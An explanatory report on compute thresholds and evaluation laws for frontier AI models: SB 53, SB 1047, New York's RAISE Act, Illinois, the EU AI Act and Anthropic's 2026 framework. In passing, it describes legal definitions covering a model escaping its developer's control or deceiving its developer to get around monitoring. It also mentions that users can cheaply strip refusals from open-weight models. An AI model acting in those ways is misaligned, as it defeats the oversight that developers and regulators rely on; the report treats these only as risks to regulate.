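# How AI companies, start-ups and researchers respond to evaluation requirements and compute thresholds

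## How compute thresholds and evaluation requirements work

Governments use mainly two instruments to regulate the developers of frontier models, the legislators' term for the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. A compute threshold is the total amount of computation used to train a model above which its developer has legal duties. An evaluation requirement is a duty to test what a model can do or tends to do, mostly for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A US presidential order of October 2023 used both, the European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws.

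A compute threshold usually determines which developers must test their models, and the tests then show how much precaution a model needs. Companies, investors and researchers disagree about where to set the threshold, who should be exempt, who should do the testing, and whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

### Training compute

Developers train a model by exposing it to a large body of data and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers advertise speed in operations per second, which has an almost identical abbreviation (FLOPS). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip that performs 312 trillion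 operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations in a week would take roughly 530,000 such chips, all running at full speed.

Outsiders can make a fair estimate without knowing anything about the chips. For language models the standard formula needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters used.

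Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. A model of this size is therefore subject to the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models but does not meet California's definition of a frontier model.

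Which computation to count is less settled than how to measure it. The Llama figure covers pre-training, the long first run over the bulk of the data. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Heim and Koessler would exclude this later training because developers and their customers repeat it many times on the same model, which makes it awkward to measure, and because it usually came to about 1 percent of the pre-training total. The highest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 percent, which would raise the figure for Llama 3.1 405B only to about 4.3 × 10^25. Developers have put far more computation into reinforcement learning since Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, so excluding it would matter more today.

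Legislators have chosen to count more than the compute used in the original training run. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, includes that run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois use nearly the same words. A recital of the EU's AI Act also mentions synthetic data generation, the use of one model to produce training material for another.

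Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count even more, because developers can use accounting tricks to get around a narrow rule. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs below $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the training of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used as a teacher for V3. They would include such teacher models. They would also include experimental branches that a developer trains and then discards, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends excluding. They would exempt resources that others have made freely available, and work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to cut safety testing to stay under a threshold.

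### Compute, capability and company size

Developers can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, which gives computation a practical advantage over the other ways of deciding whom a rule covers. Heim and Koessler add that it is cheap to calculate, that a cloud provider can verify it without learning trade secrets, and that a developer who cuts computation to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. They also call it "only a crude proxy for model capabilities", so they use the threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Evaluations of those models then determine what precautions the developer must take.

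A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which duties begin, such as being able to give useful help with a biological weapon. It is more closely tied than a compute threshold to the harm that worries legislators, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. The American state laws therefore make choosing capability thresholds part of the developer's duties. SB 53 requires a large company to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not set any thresholds itself.

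The EU has a more direct route. Its officials can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, which brings it under the heaviest duties, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that American definitions should likewise become "dynamic and, ideally, capability-based". The White House's response to Anthropic's Mythos model gives this argument some support, because it was a response to what the model could do, whatever its training compute. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026, and the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, that ability led a White House otherwise hostile to AI regulation to consider government review before release.

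Company size thresholds serve a different purpose, to spare small firms. The preamble to SB 53 mentions "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the law sets its size threshold at $500 million in annual gross revenue, including affiliates. Legislators raised the figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, measures size by spending on AI development as well as revenue. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin defended this choice, saying it keeps the rules on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and off start-ups.

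Lawmakers combine revenue, compute and capability triggers because each has a flaw when used alone. A revenue trigger would cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarket chains. A compute trigger would require the same paperwork from a young company with one very large model as from Google. A capability trigger would leave developers unsure of their duties until training had finished.

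Laws also differ in whether a developer must meet every trigger or only one. In California, New York and Illinois, the fullest duties apply only to developers with both a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. A company with such a model and revenue of $400 million must still publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework. Under European law, either the compute figure or a designation is enough. Casper and colleagues also prefer alternative triggers, with separate ones for cost and compute, because a developer can trade one against the other. Human-written data is expensive but requires no computation, while machine-generated data is cheap but requires a lot of it. Requiring both conditions spares more companies, but it also exempts any developer that manages to stay under just one threshold.

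These thresholds will become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as the value. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move thresholds in either direction. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, which is a reason to lower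 the threshold. They also bring more and smaller companies above any fixed threshold, and it may need to rise if experience shows that the models above it are harmless.

### What California and New York require

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the model for the other state laws. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue also exceeds $500 million.

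The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
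- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller companies, the report is mostly basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. In addition, they must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them, and how they protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. The framework must cover use inside the company as well as release to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets,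 a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

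SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. It requires a company to describe its approach, follow its own framework, and make no materially false or misleading statements about the risks or its compliance. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore comply more easily than one with a strict framework, as long as the framework covers the subjects the law lists. The law puts pressure on companies by making their commitments public and penalizing them for breaking those commitments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

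Amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act align it with California's SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats SB 53's definitions of frontier model, large developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word.

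The differences lie in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and the department can write further rules. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

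### Who tests, from the developer to the state

Evaluation duties differ in who runs the tests and what follows from a bad result. The lightest duties let the developer test its own model and require it to publish information about the tests. Its staff might ask the model about pathogens, give it hacking exercises, or red-team it, which means trying to trick it into misbehaving. California and New York require no more than this. Large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in the assessment, but they don't have to involve any. CSIS notes that the AI Act also lets a developer carry out the required evaluation internally or externally.

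An audit brings in an outsider to examine the company's conduct and records and check whether it did what the law and its own framework require. California's legislators removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. Illinois kept one, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

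An auditor can give a clean report to a company that faithfully follows a poor framework. Independent evaluators have a wider task. They test the model themselves or judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed evaluator of this kind. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the evaluator would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would give it much more discretion than checking whether a company kept its promises. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act, also provides for outside evaluation, with exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, sees independent verification as a middle ground between self-assessment and direct government review.

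The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release, CSIS reports. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework for this access and kept it voluntary. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed making testing compulsory. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require every developer above a compute threshold to take part before putting a model on the market.

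The heaviest duty is to wait for, or obey, a government decision about release. A government that can test a model but not block its release can publish a warning or press the company in private, but the company can still release the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would lapse after 45 days and final orders after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Outside such emergencies, developers would not need approval. In the EU, the Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model that is already on the market. None of the three American state laws contains a comparable power over releases. According to CSIS, the federal government restricted access by another means on June 12, 2026, when it used an export control directive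 to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

### The main instruments

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden issued on October 30, 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. Companies that planned to train a model above this threshold had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-team tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but state legislators had already adopted the 10^26 threshold, and most of their bills still use it.

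The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission and meet the duties that apply to such models. According to CSIS, basic duties on technical documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 FLOP.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same 72-hour limit for incident reports as New York's. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties begin. LegiScan's legislative tracking entry *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the federal FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. If Congress passed it, the act would displace the frontier-safety duties in all three state laws.

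| Instrument | Date | Trigger | Main duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | October 30, 2023 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results to the government | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | More than 10^25 FLOP, or official designation | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | In force; duties on these models since August 2025 |
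| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 29, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Publish framework and risk summaries; report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | Same as California | Publish framework and risk summaries; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
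| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 6, 2026 | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and AI spending | Publish framework and reports; audits; outside verification for the largest developers | Introduced, not enacted |

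The developers that bear most of these duties, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the French company Mistral, disagree sharply about them. Start-ups, venture investors and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have mostly joined the debate without being covered by the thresholds themselves. Researchers disagree about whether training compute is a sound trigger at all. Many of these positions took shape during the fight over SB 1047 in 2024.

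## The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. President Biden's executive order, issued about three months earlier, required developers to report on their largest models. Wiener's bill would have required those developers to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they were careless. Companies that had endorsed regulation in general now had a specific bill to judge, and many set out their views in letters that summer.

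### What the bill would have required

The final version of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The first version had only a compute threshold. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), legislators added the cost condition because the bill would otherwise have covered smaller companies as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold could change only with inflation.

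Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became a developer itself only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model were safe.

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk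 of critical harm, but it did not need an official's approval before a release.

The bill would have required developers to get an independent audit every year from January 2026. The attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the bill's $100 million minimum. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so a weak protocol could have counted against the developer after a disaster.

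### Positions before the August amendments

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, LAist reported, and opposition grew as it moved to the Assembly. In June Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. His other main argument, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), was that developers would stop releasing open models because they would be liable for harms they could not prevent, leaving a handful of models to dominate the market. Meta had a particular stake because it gave away the weights of its Llama models and could not recall the copies.

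Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024) listed both as opponents of the bill and noted that they and Meta said little about its whistleblower protections.

Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups, wrote to two Assembly committee chairs in June. It warned that SB 1047 could "undermine competition" and objected to making developers liable for misuse of their models, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). LAist reported that more than 130 founders had joined it in claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

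On August 2 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a 14-page reply to his defence of the bill. The firm objected to the burden on start-ups and argued that federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks. It wanted legislators to punish harmful conduct, not regulate the technology's development. It also feared that company officers would face criminal charges over risk statements signed under penalty of perjury. Brookings considered this fear overblown because perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement.

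Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, agreed more with Wiener about the bill's purpose. Its researcher Yacine Jernite told Fortune (2024) that making developers more accountable fit the company's past proposals, but he criticized the drafting. On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) asked Wiener to define the "reasonable assurance" of safety that the bill then required. They predicted that start-ups and universities would soon exceed the bill's compute threshold. They also compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

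Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2024) had used a similar comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. It argued that a laptop maker is not to blame if a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because the maker could not realistically have prevented this. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that the developer should have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This is a good argument for models that run on the developer's own servers, but it is weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals. Brookings cited a demonstration in which removing them took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50.

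In a letter dated July 23 and headed "Support if Amended", Anthropic declined to back the bill as it stood. It wanted the state to require a published safety protocol but leave the contents to each company, and to penalize only dishonesty unless a catastrophe occurred. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, Anthropic wanted the developer to share the liability. It proposed this approach because, it said, nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours.

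Academics were divided as well. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill in early August. According to Brookings, she argued that the shutdown duty would end open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off models that others have downloaded, and that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models. On August 7 two of the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, endorsed the bill with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, &amp; Russell*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They thought that catastrophic risks could emerge within years and that companies had too strong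 an incentive to neglect voluntary promises.

### What the amendments removed

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table is based on his list, and on Brookings for the shutdown duty.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
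| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning | Compute threshold that officials could change | The same, plus a permanent $10 million minimum |
| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release |
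| Shutdown duty | Arguably any covered model | Only models under the developer's control |

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded on August 21 and disagreed with each other. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill because he thought Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that federal agencies had the expertise on weapons and national security, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also argued that differing state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, because Kwon's main objection would have applied to almost any state law on the subject. Kwon also relied on federal action,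 citing Biden's executive order, but Trump revoked the order five months later, and by December 2026 Congress had still not passed a frontier-safety law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was "not certain of this" and he did not ask Newsom to sign (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei thought that serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. He most valued the requirement to be honest about safety protocols, since nothing then prevented a company from misrepresenting its own. He still worried that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred, and that state rules for auditors would distract them from the main dangers.

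Brookings thought the limit on penalties, which Anthropic had requested, made the bill much less protective. An industry coalition thought Wiener had conceded too little. It complained in an August 23 letter, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), that developers still faced "untenable liability risks".

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, supported the bill on X. Many people who worked for its opponents supported it too. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom on September 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In a June open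 letter, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted in its analysis of the bill, some OpenAI employees had written that they distrusted self-regulation because AI companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

### Would it have burdened start-ups?

Andreessen Horowitz made this objection in the most detail, but much of it does not match the bill's text. The firm wrote that even early-stage start-ups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs, and cited companies that had raised more than that from investors. The bill's cost threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model, regardless of how much the company had raised, and training also had to use more than 10^26 operations.

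The firm also named three models it believed had passed the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Its figures were for training those models from scratch, but the threshold applied to further training of a model that was already covered. To reach it, a start-up would have to use nearly four-fifths as much computation as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost $30 million.

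Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Brookings attributes this to a misreading of "developer", which the bill applied only to those who did the initial training or fine-tuned above the threshold. The firm's complaint that officials could change the thresholds from 2027 was better founded, since nothing in the version it read stopped them from lowering the thresholds to cover small fine-tuners. The $10 million minimum, added two weeks later, prevented this.

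However, the bill had no specific exemption for start-ups. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the very largest start-ups could afford to train a $100 million model. Because the bill had no revenue threshold, a start-up that did so would have had the same duties as Google.

Most start-ups had more reason to worry about the models they built on. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many relied on open-weight models because they could not afford to train their own, and would suffer if liability led Meta to stop releasing them. Wiener told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator that he supported open source. The August amendments partly addressed the concern. Developers no longer needed to be able to shut down copies that others controlled, and they would be liable only if their model had materially helped to cause the harm. This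 excluded cases where the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

Open-weight developers would still have faced some legal risk. Brookings acknowledged that a jury might find it careless to release the weights of a dangerous model when users could cheaply strip out its safeguards, but added that existing negligence law might already have the same result. Nearly all start-ups would thus have paid nothing directly because of the bill. Its indirect cost would have depended on how Meta and other open-weight developers reacted, which nobody could measure in advance.

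### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and his main reasons differed from the companies'. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He added that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

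The start-ups feared that the bill would cover too many developers, while Newsom feared that it would miss some dangerous models. Extending it to smaller models would have brought in the companies that Y Combinator represented. Newsom was right that size alone does not determine how dangerous a model is. That was a reason to add a second trigger, as Biden's order had done with its lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but not a reason to exempt the largest models from safety duties.

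Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and convened a group of experts to provide that evidence. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group's leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". Wiener dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown duty and the rules for cloud providers, but kept the published protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

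SB 53 is close to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, but it leaves out liability for developers whose poor frameworks contribute to a catastrophe. Amodei had warned Newsom that if the law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval.

SB 53 does not resolve the objection in Newsom's veto message either. Like SB 1047, it covers only models above a compute threshold, so it would not apply to a small, specialized model that helped someone make a weapon.

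## Anthropic's case for binding tests

SB 53 contained most of what Anthropic had asked Wiener for in 2024. In 2026, nine months after Newsom signed it, the company decided that such laws were too weak and asked governments to require outside testing and find a way to stop dangerous releases. Anthropic was now asking governments to act before any harm occurred, although in 2024 Amodei had worried that California's attorney general might do so by seeking a court order.

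### From transparency to testing

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests. It suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in annual spending on research and development or capital. Anthropic wanted the rules to be light and flexible because testing methods go out of date within months, so a detailed standard could soon require the wrong tests. The company endorsed SB 53 that September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for Congress. According to Anthropic's *Policy* page, it later backed the New York and Illinois laws too.

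In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had started with transparency. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Legislators would learn where the risks were from published test results and incident reports, and could then write narrower rules.

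By June 2026 Amodei thought this time had come. His main example was Anthropic's Mythos model, which was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from models acting on their own might come shortly after. He proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with technical tests, audits and the power to block or reverse a release. He added that governments might need stronger measures if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he did not want to write those measures yet.

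Mythos supports part of this argument because it showed that a model could be dangerous before its release and that its developer could discover this by testing. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can measure the other risks well enough to justify blocking a product. Aircraft inspectors apply tests that engineers have refined over decades, but Anthropic (2026) conceded in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published alongside the essay, that for AI "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

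### The June 2026 framework

The framework is written mainly for the US federal government. A developer must meet two conditions to fall under it:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute figure matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The lower figure affects Anthropic itself. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The investor David Sacks objected to the lower figure.

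Under the spending test, a developer with a very large model and almost no sales would also have all the duties in Anthropic's framework if it spent $1.2 billion a year on research. California's SB 53 gives such a developer only the basic duties. Anthropic's framework would still exempt small companies, however much computation they used.

Anthropic defended these figures by saying they reflect what it currently takes to train a dangerous model. It admitted that this amount of computation may fall over time, in which case "it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities". The framework does not specify what such a threshold would measure or who would set it. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year and could add one then. Until it did, a company that built a dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have no duties under the framework, whatever its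 revenue.

Developers would test for four kinds of risk: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems escaping human control, and automated research and development. Automated research and development counts where it could speed up or worsen the other three, for example if a model could do much of the work of designing a more dangerous successor. Anthropic chose these four because it thought they could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term.

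The developer would publish a safety framework, follow it, name the executive responsible for it, and certify each year that it had complied. A system card describes a model's abilities and test results. The developer would publish one whenever it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier models in a risk category, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

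The larger addition to the state laws is a risk report at least every six months. California ties its transparency reports to releases, whereas the reports Anthropic proposes would cover all the models a developer offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. For each of the four risks, the developer would explain how harm might occur, what its models can do, what precautions it takes, and how much risk remains. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details, but an outsider reading the public version should still be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic thought six months might be too long an interval if AI progress accelerated.

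Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator, a person or organization with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether the report was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether it disagreed with any of the company's risk estimates. The developer could require the evaluator to keep details such as a model's architecture confidential, but generally could not stop it from publishing concerns, including about the company's conduct during the review.

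This right to publish matters because a developer choosing its own evaluator has a reason to prefer a lenient one, a problem Anthropic called "evaluator shopping". It suggested that officials rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggested paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund, so that none would depend on a single customer. A government agency could eventually run the evaluations itself.

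On blocking releases, Anthropic offered several options and did not choose among them. In the most developed one, an agency would look for any of four violations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

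The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on a model already in use. Penalties for the first three violations would give the evaluation rules some force, because a company could be barred from releasing its next model for obstructing its evaluator, even if nobody had shown that its models were dangerous.

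Anthropic was also wary of giving officials this power, and it proposed optional safeguards. One would require the agency to go to court, though in an emergency it could issue temporary orders that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Another would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. Others would let companies appeal quickly and require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic wrote that policymakers could begin with a "lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice as models improved and the supply of evaluators grew.

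### The draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). On several points that the framework had left open, though, the bill adopted the option that favoured developers.

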